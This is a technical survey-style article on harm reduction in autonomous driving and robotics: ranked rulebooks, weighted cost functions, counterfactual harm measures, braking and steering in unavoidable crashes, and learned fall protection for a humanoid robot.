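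A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the ranking leaves two rules unordered, it may leave two outcomes unordered. A car passing a stationary vehicle might stay in its lane and pass very close, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, neither outcome is better, and the manufacturer can decide. Engineers can refine a rulebook by ranking two unordered rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses an existing strict preference.

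They also tested a collision that the car could not avoid. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The experimenters limited braking to 3.5 m/s², at which the car needs 12.9 m to stop. With one rule that penalised impact speed in any collision, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The experimenters then split the rule in two and ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those someone else caused. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

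Changing the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit, and the planner chose a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Because the priority is strict, the planner would choose a fatal collision that is not the car's fault over a gentle one that is. Placing a rule about injury above both rules would prevent this, and fault would then matter only between equally harmful outcomes. The example also depends on the artificial limit on braking. If the car braked at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples, it would stop in 6.4 m, well short of both vehicles.

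Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They rank human safety first and consider every other priority open to discussion. In their view, national or global regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, because engineers should not make those choices alone.

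### Relaxing the lowest rules first

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combines a ranking with a model of the vehicle's motion, because ranking outcomes isn't enough to determine how a car should steer. Any two rules must be ranked one above the other or treated as equal, so every pair of outcomes can be compared. Each rule becomes a constraint on the controls at every moment, and a solver looks for the lowest-effort controls that meet all the constraints.

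If the solver finds no solution, the program starts again with the lowest-ranked group of rules relaxed. It allows violations of those rules but adds their size to the quantity the solver minimizes, which keeps them small. If there is still no solution, it moves on to more important rules. The physical limits of the vehicle, such as its maximum braking, are never relaxed. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane and the car cannot keep clear of everyone, stay in its lane and maintain the minimum speed all at once. The program gives up the minimum speed first and then, if necessary, the lane, and keeps the clearance from the pedestrian for as long as it can. This is one way to handle safety filters that have no solution near the edge of the safe set.

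Xiao and colleagues use the same procedure to judge a drive afterwards. A recorded trajectory fails if the program can find another that violates the ranked rules less. This version treats the movements of all other road users as known, so it may fail a car for missing an option that was apparent only in hindsight. A second version, for use while driving, uses what the car's sensors can detect and recomputes the plan as the car moves.

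### Strict priority and weighted sums

The main alternative to ranking is a weighted sum, in which each rule's violation carries a penalty and the planner minimises the total. This lets the planner accept a small breach of one rule to avoid a large breach of another. Under strict priority, the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. Suppose the top rule minimises the energy transferred to people and the next minimises damage to property. If the planner must either brush a pedestrian's sleeve with a force they would barely notice or demolish an empty shop without touching anyone, strict priority requires it to demolish the shop.

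A weighted sum would accept the brush, but with the same weights, enough property damage would also justify breaking someone's leg. Raising the weight on people increases the amount of damage required but doesn't remove the tradeoff. Suppose the weight on the high rule is 1,000 times that on the low one, and violations of the low rule can reach 10. Any breach of the high rule smaller than 0.01 can then still be outweighed by a large enough violation of the low rule. A large enough weight can reproduce strict priority exactly only when the high rule has a smallest possible breach, for example because it counts injured people.

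An obvious compromise is to keep the ranking but ignore small differences. It can produce circular preferences. Suppose differences of less than 1 on the top rule count as ties, and three options have these violations:

| Option | Top rule | Lower rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B tie on the top rule, so B beats A on the lower rule. B and C also tie on the top rule, so C beats B on the lower one. But A and C differ by 1.2 on the top rule, too much for a tie, so A beats C and the planner has no best option. Fixed bands, such as "no contact", "light contact" and "injury", prevent this cycle, but a tiny change in the predicted force at a boundary between bands can then change which option wins.

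Uncertainty causes a further problem for strict priority. Every manoeuvre carries some small probability of injury, and two manoeuvres almost never carry the same probability. If the top rule minimises that probability, it decides nearly every choice, and the lower rules have almost no effect. A car that followed such a rule literally might never start driving. In practice, somebody has to set a threshold below which the top rule treats the risk as zero.

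### Whose harm counts

All these methods require a decision about whether an injury to one person counts the same as an injury to another. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* weights everyone's injuries equally and minimises the total. In its scenario, a car carrying up to two people brakes and must either hit a rigid barrier or steer into a group of up to four pedestrians. The paper contrasts this approach with a car that always stays on course. It cites a survey in which 75% of participants wanted the car to take the path with the fewest deaths, and argues that predicting injuries extends the same reasoning to crashes that people may survive.

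Minimising total harm can penalise people for protecting themselves. A motorcyclist with a helmet will usually suffer less than one without, so a car that must hit one of them and minimises injury will aim for the one with the helmet. Similarly, older pedestrians are more likely to die in an impact at a given speed, so a planner with an accurate injury curve would steer towards younger people. The paper avoids this by holding age fixed, which makes its predictions less accurate.

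In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that cover such cases. They put human life above animals and property, and forbid any choice between people based on personal features such as age or sex. They also forbid weighing victims against one another, but say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission held that designers cannot standardise the decision in a true dilemma between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

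The permission to reduce injuries seems to conflict with the ban on offsetting victims against one another. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a general policy from a decision about identified people. A rule that cars always brake as hard as they can lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash. Steering into one pedestrian to spare two others shifts the harm onto a particular person. The distinction is less clear in software, because the same code implements both the general policy and the decision in the moment.

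Distributing risk fairly is a different aim from minimising total risk. Suppose one manoeuvre gives each of a car's two occupants a 5% risk of serious injury, and another gives a cyclist an 8% risk. The second has the lower total risk (8% against 10%), but the first has the lower maximum risk for any one person (5% against 8%) and places the risk on the people who chose to travel by car. Someone who cares only about the number of injuries should still choose the second, so the disagreement is about values, and better estimates of injury risk will not resolve it.

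Vehicle weight shows how far private safety and total safety can diverge. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Wieberneit, Crisostomi et al., 2025) cites US figures for deaths per 10,000 crashes.

| Vehicle | Deaths in the vehicle itself | Deaths in the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest 1% (about 2,300 lb) | 15.8 | 2.6 |
| Middle of the sample (about 3,500 lb) | 6.6 | 5.7 |
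| Heaviest 1% (about 6,800 lb) | 4.1 | 37 |

A buyer who considers only the people in their own vehicle would do best to choose the heaviest. But crashes involving the heaviest vehicles cause about 41 deaths per 10,000 crashes when everyone is counted, more than three times the rate for medium-weight vehicles. These are averages from real traffic, so differences in drivers, speeds and roads may explain part of the gap.

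Wieberneit and colleagues respond with separate limits on delta-v for "risk to self" and "risk to others", and recommend a speed for each vehicle that keeps within both. Suppose both limits are 5 m/s and a 2,000 kg car is behind a 1,000 kg one. The limit for the heavy car's occupants would allow it to close at 15 m/s, but the limit for the people ahead allows only 7.5 m/s. If both cars weighed 1,000 kg, the limits would allow 10 m/s. With separate limits, safety for the heavy car's occupants cannot compensate for danger to others, as it could if the two risks were added together.

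Many engineers object that real cars rarely face the clear-cut dilemmas in these debates. A car can seldom predict exactly who each manoeuvre will hurt, and its estimates are often too rough to separate the options. The Uber car in Tempe needed to recognise one pedestrian and brake, not choose between victims. These engineers argue that work on perception and brakes would save more lives than work on ethical steering.

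Every cost function already distributes risk, so that argument about priorities, though good, does not remove the ethical question. Suppose a car passes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. If the car moves 20 cm away from the cyclist, the chance of hitting the cyclist might fall from 3 to 1 in 10 million, while the chance of hitting the lorry rises from 1 to 2 in 10 million. No single passenger would notice the shift, but over 10 million such passes it prevents two collisions with cyclists and adds one with a lorry. An engineer who sets the car's position purely for comfort makes the same kind of trade without calculating it. Keeping to the middle of the lane is no more neutral, because it also leaves the cyclist with a particular share of the risk.

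### Harm compared with what would have happened

Expected harm scores an injury in the same way whether the controller caused it or merely failed to prevent it. Counterfactual definitions compare the outcome with what would have happened to the same person if the system had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed such a measure in 2022. In simplified form, where U is how good an outcome is for the person,

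harm = average of max{0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome)}.

The analyst chooses a default action as the baseline. If a person ends up better off than under the default, the harm is zero and the difference counts as a benefit. Because the formula takes the maximum before averaging, a benefit to one person cannot cancel harm to another.

Suppose a car brakes in a straight line by default, and this would injure 50 people in 100 crashes. Two steering policies would each reduce that number to 30.

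| In 100 crashes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Injured under both the default and the policy | 30 | 20 |
| Injured under the default only | 20 | 30 |
| Injured under the policy only | 0 | 10 |

Policies A and B have the same expected harm of 30 injuries. Policy A causes no counterfactual harm, but policy B injures 10 people who would have been unhurt under the default. A controller can give such injuries an extra weight λ. A third policy that injured 25 people, 10 of whom would have been safe under the default, would then score 25 + 10λ, which is better than policy A's 30 only if λ is below 0.5.

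Nobody can observe what would happen to the same person under both policies. Crash statistics would show 30 injuries under each, so distinguishing the policies would require a causal model of the crashes. The measure therefore needs this model as well as an injury curve, and any errors in the model will affect the measure.

The choice of default can also change whether an action counts as harm. A car that brakes from 15 to 7.5 m/s before it hits an obstacle has benefited its occupants compared with a car that does not brake, but harmed them compared with a car that detected the obstacle at 20 m and stopped. The default also matters in the choice between the barrier and the pedestrians. If the default is to stay on course into the barrier, steering into the pedestrians harms them, while hitting the barrier harms nobody. If the default is that everyone gets home safely, both options cause harm.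 A designer who picks "stay on course" as the default has already given the pedestrians extra protection, even though the formula's result looks like a calculation. Using a model of a careful human driver as the default also requires a judgement about how careful that driver is.

Simple comparison with a default also fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose an autonomous car hits a pedestrian whom the next car would have hit just as hard a second later. The formula gives zero harm, although the autonomous car plainly injured the pedestrian. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, also in 2022, addressed such cases with a formal theory of causation that can identify the actual cause even when a backup exists. Roughly, their definition says an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of well-being and causes them a worse outcome than an alternative action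 would have.

This separates the manoeuvre in an unavoidable crash from the events that made the crash unavoidable. Suppose a car hits a safety fence because every other option would have injured its passenger more. Choosing the fence therefore did not harm the passenger, even though they ended up below the default level of "unhurt". An earlier decision to drive too fast for the visibility may well have harmed them. Setting the default level still requires a judgement about what people are entitled to expect. A pedestrian on a crossing can reasonably expect not to be hit, but the right level is less clear for someone who runs across a motorway at night.

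## Reducing the severity of a collision

A vehicle that can no longer avoid a collision can often still make it less severe. It can reduce the impact speed, change the angle, arrange for the impact to land on a stronger part of its body, hit one object instead of another, and influence where it goes afterwards. All of these depend on the same limited tyre grip, and the controller often has less than a second to act.

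Impact speed usually affects severity the most. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* estimates a pedestrian's risk of death as 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. The car in the earlier examples could brake from 15 to 7.5 m/s before reaching the obstacle. If the obstacle were a pedestrian, this braking would reduce the estimated risk of death from 11.5% to 1.1%.

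The angle of impact determines how much of a car's speed is directed into the obstacle. A car that hits a smooth wall at 15 m/s and an angle of 20 degrees to the wall has a speed of only 5.1 m/s perpendicular to it. If the car slides along the wall without friction, it loses about an eighth of its kinetic energy, whereas a head-on impact would take nearly all of it. After the glancing impact, the car continues along the wall at 14 m/s and needs another 14 m to stop, so this impact is better only if those 14 m are clear.

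The point of contact affects how severe a collision is, because a car's door protects the people inside much less than its front does. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* accounts for this by weighting collisions by direction, and it also allows for uncertainty in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

### Why braking usually comes first

Braking lowers the speed of any collision that follows, including one with an object the sensors have not yet detected. It also needs no free space beside the car. A car that swerves keeps most of its speed, so swerving helps only if the car avoids a collision or hits something softer.

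Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 12 m from the obstacle, and has to move 2 m sideways to clear it. Steering at 5 m/s² moves the car 1.6 m in the 0.8 seconds available, so it hits the obstacle with the outer 40 cm of its front, at about 15 m/s. Full braking would have cut the speed to 7.5 m/s. The failed swerve leaves the car with four times as much kinetic energy as braking would have, and puts the impact on one corner, where less of the front structure can absorb it.

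*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* tested whether a program could learn when steering is worthwhile. The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned a higher score. It practised in a driving simulator on emergencies that began 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It received simplified camera images in which each pixel carried a label such as "pedestrian" or "road", and it controlled both the brakes and the steering. One version lost a point for every person involved in a collision, while the other lost points according to each person's estimated risk of injury.

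The study reports a collision rate up to 60% lower than with braking in a straight line, the best result across the speeds and warning times tested. The injury results varied more. With half a second's warning at 20 m/s, the version trained on injury risk cut a pedestrian's risk of severe injury from 5.4% to 1.1%. The version that only counted people sometimes did worse than braking. At 20 m/s with 0.75 seconds' warning, it raised the risk to car occupants from 0.60% to 0.75%, while the version trained on injury risk lowered it to 0.12%. A swerve that prevents one collision can cause another, and a reward that treats all collisions alike does not train the program to choose the milder one.

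Steering played a larger role in a more recent simulation, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) modelled a truck blocking the road at a T-junction and tested 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and warning time on a dry road. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of these cases, and manoeuvres that included steering or controlled drifting avoided it in 81%. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

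These averages appear to count an avoided collision as 0 km/h. If so, the remaining collisions average about 34 km/h with braking alone and 47 km/h with the evasive manoeuvres, and most of the improvement came from avoiding collisions rather than making the remaining ones less severe. The higher average does not mean that steering made those collisions worse, because the ones it could not prevent were probably the hardest cases.

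Arab and colleagues classed only 1.9% of the combinations as cases where the car could not avoid the truck but could still reduce the damage. They attribute the low figure to the junction, where stopping and steering around the truck are about equally difficult. The figure also depends on how such cases are defined. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that steering avoided or softened the collision in 91% of combinations, with softening alone accounting for ten percentage points of that.

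Steering fails more abruptly than braking when there is little space or grip. In eight further tests with different gap widths, steering around the truck never succeeded when the gap was narrow, while braking succeeded half the time. With one second's warning on very slippery roads, no manoeuvre avoided the truck at any speed. Arab and colleagues also note that the car may swerve for an obstacle that does not exist, swerve into the path of oncoming traffic, or straighten up before it has passed the truck.

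### Braking with another vehicle close behind

Full braking can also be the wrong choice. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) studied three vehicles driving in a line. Vehicle 1 brakes as hard as it can for an unexpected obstacle and alerts the other two by radio. Vehicle 3, at the back, also brakes as hard as it can once it receives the alert. A program controls only vehicle 2, which has data on the others' speeds, distances and maximum braking. The aim is to minimise the harm to all three vehicles.

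When two vehicles collide at a closing speed w, the paper defines the harm as

- to the vehicle in front: w² × m_behind / (m_front + m_behind)
- to the vehicle behind: w² × m_front / (m_front + m_behind)

where m is mass. The lighter vehicle suffers more of the harm, but the two amounts always add up to w². The total harm is therefore the sum of the squared closing speeds of all the collisions.

The paper's own settings show why full braking can increase this total. Vehicles 1 and 3 travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Vehicle 2 travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². Communication delays mean that vehicle 2 starts braking after 0.5 seconds and vehicle 3 after 0.8 seconds. With gaps of 10 m, and treating the vehicles as points, constant braking by vehicle 2 gives these results:

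| Braking by vehicle 2 | Result | Total harm (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | It hits vehicle 1 at 6.5 m/s | 42 |
| 5 m/s² | No collision | 0 |
| 6 m/s² | Vehicle 3 hits it at 3.8 m/s | 14 |
| 7 m/s² | Vehicle 3 hits it at 5.7 m/s | 33 |

At full braking, vehicle 2 would stop 11 m short of vehicle 1 if nothing hit it from behind. Braking less hard would use most of that space to give vehicle 3 more room to stop. If vehicle 2 brakes at any constant rate between about 4.7 and 5.3 m/s², all three vehicles stop without touching. With full braking, a longer gap can make the collision worse, because vehicle 2 slows down earlier and faster than vehicle 3, and the difference in speed has more time to grow before the collision. Shortening both gaps from 10 m to 7 m reduces the harm from full braking from 33 to 27.

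Wang and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. In the first, which they call the "non-ethical" strategy, vehicle 2 always brakes as hard as it can. The second, an earlier method by two of them and another researcher, calculates the constant braking level that causes the least total harm.

The learned controller can change its braking from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO limits how much the controller can change in each update, while SAC encourages it to keep trying varied actions. The reward penalizes the squared closing speed of each collision, short gaps, short times to collision, and abrupt changes in braking. It adds a bonus if no vehicles collide.

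The final system is a hybrid. When an emergency alert arrives, it simulates the learned controller's braking and adds up the predicted harm. It uses the learned controller only if that harm is no greater than the harm from the best constant braking. Wang and colleagues tested the hybrid in 10,000 random simulated emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

| Strategy for vehicle 2 | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
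|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The hybrids caused 83% less harm than full braking and 42 to 43% less than the best constant braking. Most of the improvement over full braking came from braking less hard.

The hybrids also avoided nearly all the avoidable collisions, while many of these still occurred with constant braking. A collision is certain, whatever vehicle 2 does, if vehicle 3's stopping point lies beyond vehicle 1's. This is true in about 56% of emergencies with the paper's ranges of speeds and gaps.

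Comparing the two predictions matters most when the controller is poorly trained. In a separate test of 5,000 emergencies, Wang and colleagues used a controller whose training they had stopped early. On its own, it collided in 75% of emergencies, compared with 85% for the best constant braking, but caused more harm on average (12.2 compared with 9.9). The hybrid reduced collisions to 60% and average harm to 7.4. This protection depends on the accuracy of the simulation, because the system compares predicted harms.

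Some of the learned behaviour would alarm a passenger. In one test, vehicle 1 was only 5 m ahead of vehicle 2 but travelling 4 m/s faster. The PPO controller accelerated towards vehicle 1 before braking fully, to stay clear of vehicle 3 behind. The SAC controller braked through most of the same emergency and kept more distance from vehicle 1. Both controllers had the same reward, but they balanced the risks in front and behind differently.

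### Planning for the least injury

In the three-vehicle problem, the only choice is how hard to brake. Planners that can also steer have to compare collisions with different kinds of object. The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* describes a planner that compares the available options once a collision is inevitable and picks the least serious outcome. In *Employing Severity of Injury to Contextualize Complex Risk Mitigation Scenarios*, Serafim Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues (2020) found that earlier planners mostly considered only the occupants of the planner's own car.

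They proposed a map that also covers everyone the car might hit. It divides the surroundings into cells. For each cell, the program estimates the probability that something occupies it, identifies the type of object, and predicts how fast the car would hit it. It then looks up the risk of slight injury, severe injury and death on a curve for that type of object. The cost of the cell is

probability of occupancy × (w₁ × slight + w₂ × severe + w₃ × death).

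The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can differ between pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants. Serafim Guardini and colleagues leave the final values to manufacturers and government policy.

Multiplying each injury score by the probability of occupancy makes the choice depend on how well the sensors detect each object. Suppose a barrier is certainly ahead and has an injury score of 0.1, while a pedestrian beside it would have a score of 0.5. If the program estimates a 30% probability that the pedestrian is there, the weighted scores are 0.10 and 0.15, and it steers towards the barrier. If poor light lowers that probability to 15%, the pedestrian's weighted score falls to 0.075, and the program steers towards the pedestrian. A wrong label, like those in the Tempe crash, can have the same effect because the program then uses the wrong injury curve.

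*Minimal Injury Risk Motion Planning using Active Mitigation*, a later paper from the same group, uses such a map to choose a manoeuvre. Its planner simulates many possible sequences of steering and braking and favours those with the lowest value on its cost function. The group ran the planner in real time on a real vehicle, adding simulated obstacles to the sensor data so that nobody was in danger. The planner found collision-free paths where they existed and otherwise chose the target with the lowest total risk of injury. This shows that a car can do the calculation in time, but the test could not check the predicted injuries because the obstacles were simulated.

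*Pre-crash Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Unavoidable Collision Scenarios* (Parseh, 2022) also covers planning for the last moments before impact. One method in this field uses records of real accidents to relate the point of impact to the occupants' injuries. It then searches a library of precomputed manoeuvres, which saves time during the emergency but limits the choice to those in the library. *RCMS* (2023) criticises this kind of restriction in an earlier planner, because a small change in the path may determine whether the car hits anything.

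### Motion after the first impact

The first impact may not be the worst one. Suppose a car can either hit a parked vehicle squarely at 6 m/s and stop, or clip it at 5 m/s and slide on, with a 20% chance of meeting oncoming traffic at a closing speed of 20 m/s. If severity is measured by squared closing speed, the direct hit scores 36, while the glancing one scores 25 for the first impact and an expected 80 for the second. A planner that considered only the first impact would choose the glancing hit.

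Arab and colleagues cite a 2023 planner by Parseh, Nybacka and Asplund that accounts for motion after the impact when choosing how to collide. Predicting that motion is difficult because an off-centre impact makes the car spin, and a small difference in the initial spin can send it along a very different path. The brakes still strongly influence the path if they work after the impact.

*Post-Impact Motion Planning and Tracking Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that takes over after a collision. It plans a new path and stabilises the car to prevent further collisions, since a human driver may have lost control by then. Such a controller has to keep working until the car is safe. *RCMS* warns that the earlier planner it criticises switches off after a fixed time, which could return control while the car is still in danger.

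### Errors in the predictions

All these methods rely on simplified measures of severity. In *How to Brake?*, a collision at a closing speed of 15 m/s has a total harm of 225 whatever the vehicles weigh. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* uses Joksch's fourth-power formula for occupants. At that speed, with one person in each vehicle, this formula gives 0.006 expected deaths if the vehicles weigh the same and 0.02 if one weighs four times as much as the other, because the lighter vehicle undergoes most of the change in speed. The number of occupants matters too, but the harm formula in *How to Brake?* treats a full minibus and an empty van of the same weight alike.

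Impact speed is also uncertain. Serafim Guardini and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the speed that full braking would remove in the time to collision. If that time is calculated assuming constant speed, the estimate for the car 12 m from the obstacle is 15 − 7 × 0.8, or 9.4 m/s. But braking also delays the impact, so the true impact speed is 7.5 m/s. On the pedestrian curve above, this error nearly doubles the estimated risk of death. It would affect the choice of target if it were larger for one object than another.

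Predictions of what other drivers will do can matter even more. In the three-vehicle example with 10 m gaps, suppose vehicle 1 can brake at 8 m/s², not the 6 m/s² it reported. If vehicle 2 brakes at 5 m/s², it hits vehicle 1 at 8 m/s, causing a harm of at least 64. With full braking, vehicle 2 would have stopped in time, and the only collision would have been the rear impact, with a harm of 33.

Vehicle 3 may also react later than expected. If its human driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, vehicle 3 hits vehicle 2 at 9.4 m/s when vehicle 2 brakes fully, and at 6.3 m/s when vehicle 2 brakes at 5 m/s². But with the gentler braking, the impact also pushes vehicle 2 into vehicle 1. This second collision cancels most or all of the benefit, depending on how much the vehicles bounce. Vehicle 2 should therefore brake less than fully only when it has reliable information about the vehicles in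 front and behind.

*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* assumes that other road users do nothing to avoid the collision. But a pedestrian may jump back into the path of a car swerving around them. Two automated cars could also swerve into the same gap. KTH's *Agreeing on how to collide* (2021) raises this problem for cars from different manufacturers with separate collision-avoidance systems. Braking in a straight line is easier for others to predict, which is another reason to prefer it when the benefit of steering is small.

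Computing time reduces the benefit further. The 2019 program needed about 100 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics processor. With half a second's warning, 100 milliseconds is a fifth of the time available. In the earlier example with the obstacle at 12 m, a 100-millisecond delay raised the impact speed by 1.3 m/s. The car can avoid much of this increase by braking immediately and changing course when the planner finishes. If another vehicle is close behind, the controller may need to calculate in advance how hard to brake and update this as the gaps change.

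## Reducing the damage of a robot's fall

In an unavoidable collision, a car can change little except how fast and where it hits. A falling humanoid robot has more options because it can move its arms, legs and waist to change which parts land first and how long the ground takes to stop them.

Suppose a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.6 m before the robot touches the ground. If the ground then stops it within 1 cm, the average force is about 21,000 N. If the robot's arms fold under it and lengthen the stopping distance to 10 cm, the average force is about 2,400 N.

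Engineers first programmed protective falling motions by hand. *UKEMI* (Fujiwara, Kanehiro and colleagues, 2002) describes a falling motion, named after the breakfalls of judo, designed to minimise damage to a humanoid. *The First Human-Size Humanoid that can Fall Over Safely and Stand-up Again* (2003) describes a robot that squatted and then extended its legs to reduce the impact of falling backwards, while shock-absorbing parts kept the force within a permissible range. According to *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025), early methods mostly dealt with slow robots that fell forwards or backwards. Newer controllers learn to fall in simulation, where they can practise falls in every direction.

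### Learning to recognise a fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a protective system built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. While the robot walks, a small neural network checks its movements 50 times a second. When the network predicts a fall, a protective controller replaces the walking controller.

To train both parts, Meng and colleagues made a simulated robot fall. They used six kinds of disturbance:

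- sensor noise 2 to 10 times stronger than the walking controller had met in training
- sudden changes in the torso's speed, up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways
- a supporting foot that slips at 1 m/s
- uneven ground and obstacles up to 15 cm high
- delays of up to 0.2 seconds between sensing and acting
- joints and a centre of mass that differ from those the walking controller expects

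Each run combined one to three of these. The result was 81,920 recorded falls, of which 16,384 served for validation.

The network needed examples labelled "safe" or "falling", but it is hard to identify when a stumble becomes an unavoidable fall. Meng and colleagues labelled only the clearer cases. If the robot hit the ground at time T, they labelled everything up to 2T/3 as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left the time in between out of the training. In a three-second run with a falling window of 0.2 seconds, the first 2 seconds are labelled safe and the next 0.8 seconds are left out.

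When everything before the last 0.2 seconds counted as safe, training penalised the network for predicting a fall 0.3 seconds before impact, even if the robot was clearly falling. Removing the ambiguous moments reduced false alarms from 0.35% to 0.06% of stable states and increased the warning time from 0.18 to 0.41 seconds.

The network is a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from one reading to the next. This helps it distinguish a brief wobble from a continuing loss of balance. Its inputs are the tilt and rotation of the robot's body and the angle and speed of each joint, and it makes each prediction in less than half a millisecond.

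Its labels show only that the walking controller failed to prevent a fall, not that the robot had reached a state from which a fall was unavoidable. The labels also depend on the length of the run, so similar movements can receive different labels. The safe label ends 2 seconds before impact in a six-second run, but only 0.3 seconds before impact in a 0.9-second run.

### How often the predictor would be wrong

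A false-alarm rate of 0.06% sounds low, but the network makes 180,000 predictions an hour. Meng and colleagues tested three lengths for the falling window:

| Time before impact labelled as falling | False-alarm rate | Warning time | False alarms per hour at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 72 |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 108 |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 288 |

The paper's text gives the 0.41-second warning for the 0.1-second window, but its table gives it for the 0.2-second window. The false-alarm rate of 0.06% in the conclusion matches the table.

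The hourly figures hold only if errors are independent and normal operation resembles the test data. One awkward step can cause several errors in a row, so 108 errors may come from far fewer incidents. The validation runs also included deliberate disturbances, so ordinary walking may produce fewer errors. But a single false alarm can make a working robot drop to the floor.

On the real robot, gentle pushes never triggered the protective controller. At an error rate of 0.06%, ten minutes of operation would produce about 18 errors, so the value of this result depends on how long the tests lasted. Switching to the protective controller only after three alarms in a row would eliminate isolated errors and use 40 of the 410 milliseconds available, but it would not help much with errors that come in clusters.

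### Rewarding a less damaging fall

Meng and colleagues trained the protective controller with reinforcement learning. Because impacts are so brief, most of a fall provides little information about damage. The team therefore limited each practice fall to 40 decisions, or 0.8 seconds at the real robot's decision rate, and focused on the time between the alarm and the end of the impact.

The reward penalises three kinds of load: contact forces, forces inside the joints and excessive torque on the joints. For contact forces, the penalty is

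(1/N) × sum of sᵢfᵢ + 0.3 × largest sᵢfᵢ,

where N is the number of body parts in contact, fᵢ is the contact force on part i beyond the part's own weight, and sᵢ is its sensitivity. The head and hands have a sensitivity of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. Meng and colleagues based these values on replacement cost and on how important each part is to the robot's operation.

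A force of 2 N on a hand therefore counts as much as 4,000 N on the torso. This is still a weighted sum, but for the forces in a typical fall, it works almost like a strict rule against landing on the head or hands.

The formula also gives a lower penalty when the load is spread. If the torso takes 3,000 N alone, the penalty is 1,950. If the torso and a thigh take 1,500 N each, it drops to 975. But the penalty also drops, to 1,200, if the torso still takes 3,000 N and the thigh barely touches the ground, because the average now includes a second body part. The controller can therefore improve its score without reducing the main impact, although the term for the largest force limits this effect.

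The joint-force penalty compares the force through each joint with that joint's mechanical limit. It uses joint forces instead of contact forces between neighbouring parts, which the simulator often miscalculates because the parts' shapes overlap slightly. The formula as printed penalises forces both below and above the limit, although its stated purpose is to prevent excessive loads. The torque penalty applies only when the external torque on a joint exceeds the motor's rated maximum. Smaller penalties discourage jerky movement.

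Training had two stages. In the first, the robot had a simplified body shape and started in random poses just above the ground. In the second, it had its full shape and started from states in the recorded falls that the predictor had classified as unsafe. The two stages took 280 hours of graphics-processor time.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

Meng and colleagues compared SafeFall with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In these responses, the robot kept trying to walk, held its standing pose, or damped its joints, meaning that the motors resisted movement without aiming for any particular pose. The table gives average peak values per fall.

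| Response | Contact force | Joint torque | Joint force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 4,096 N | 99% |
| Hold the standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 3,064 N | 82% |
| Damp the joints | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 2,844 N | 56% |
| SafeFall after the first stage | 2,768 N | 295 N·m | 2,360 N | 43% |
| SafeFall after both stages | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 1,361 N | 0.7% |

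The SafeFall paper's headline result is that its method reduced peak contact force by 68.3% and joint torque by 78.4% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Figures in the paper's table suggest reductions of about 59% and 57% compared with damping. Damping is the more useful comparison because it needs no trained falling controller and already prevents much of the damage.

The second training stage accounts for most of this improvement. After the first stage, the contact force with SafeFall was only 12% lower than with damping. The second stage changed both the starting states and the body model, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. SafeFall's contact force also varied widely from fall to fall, with a standard deviation of 1,008 N, nearly as large as the average, so some falls were still severe.

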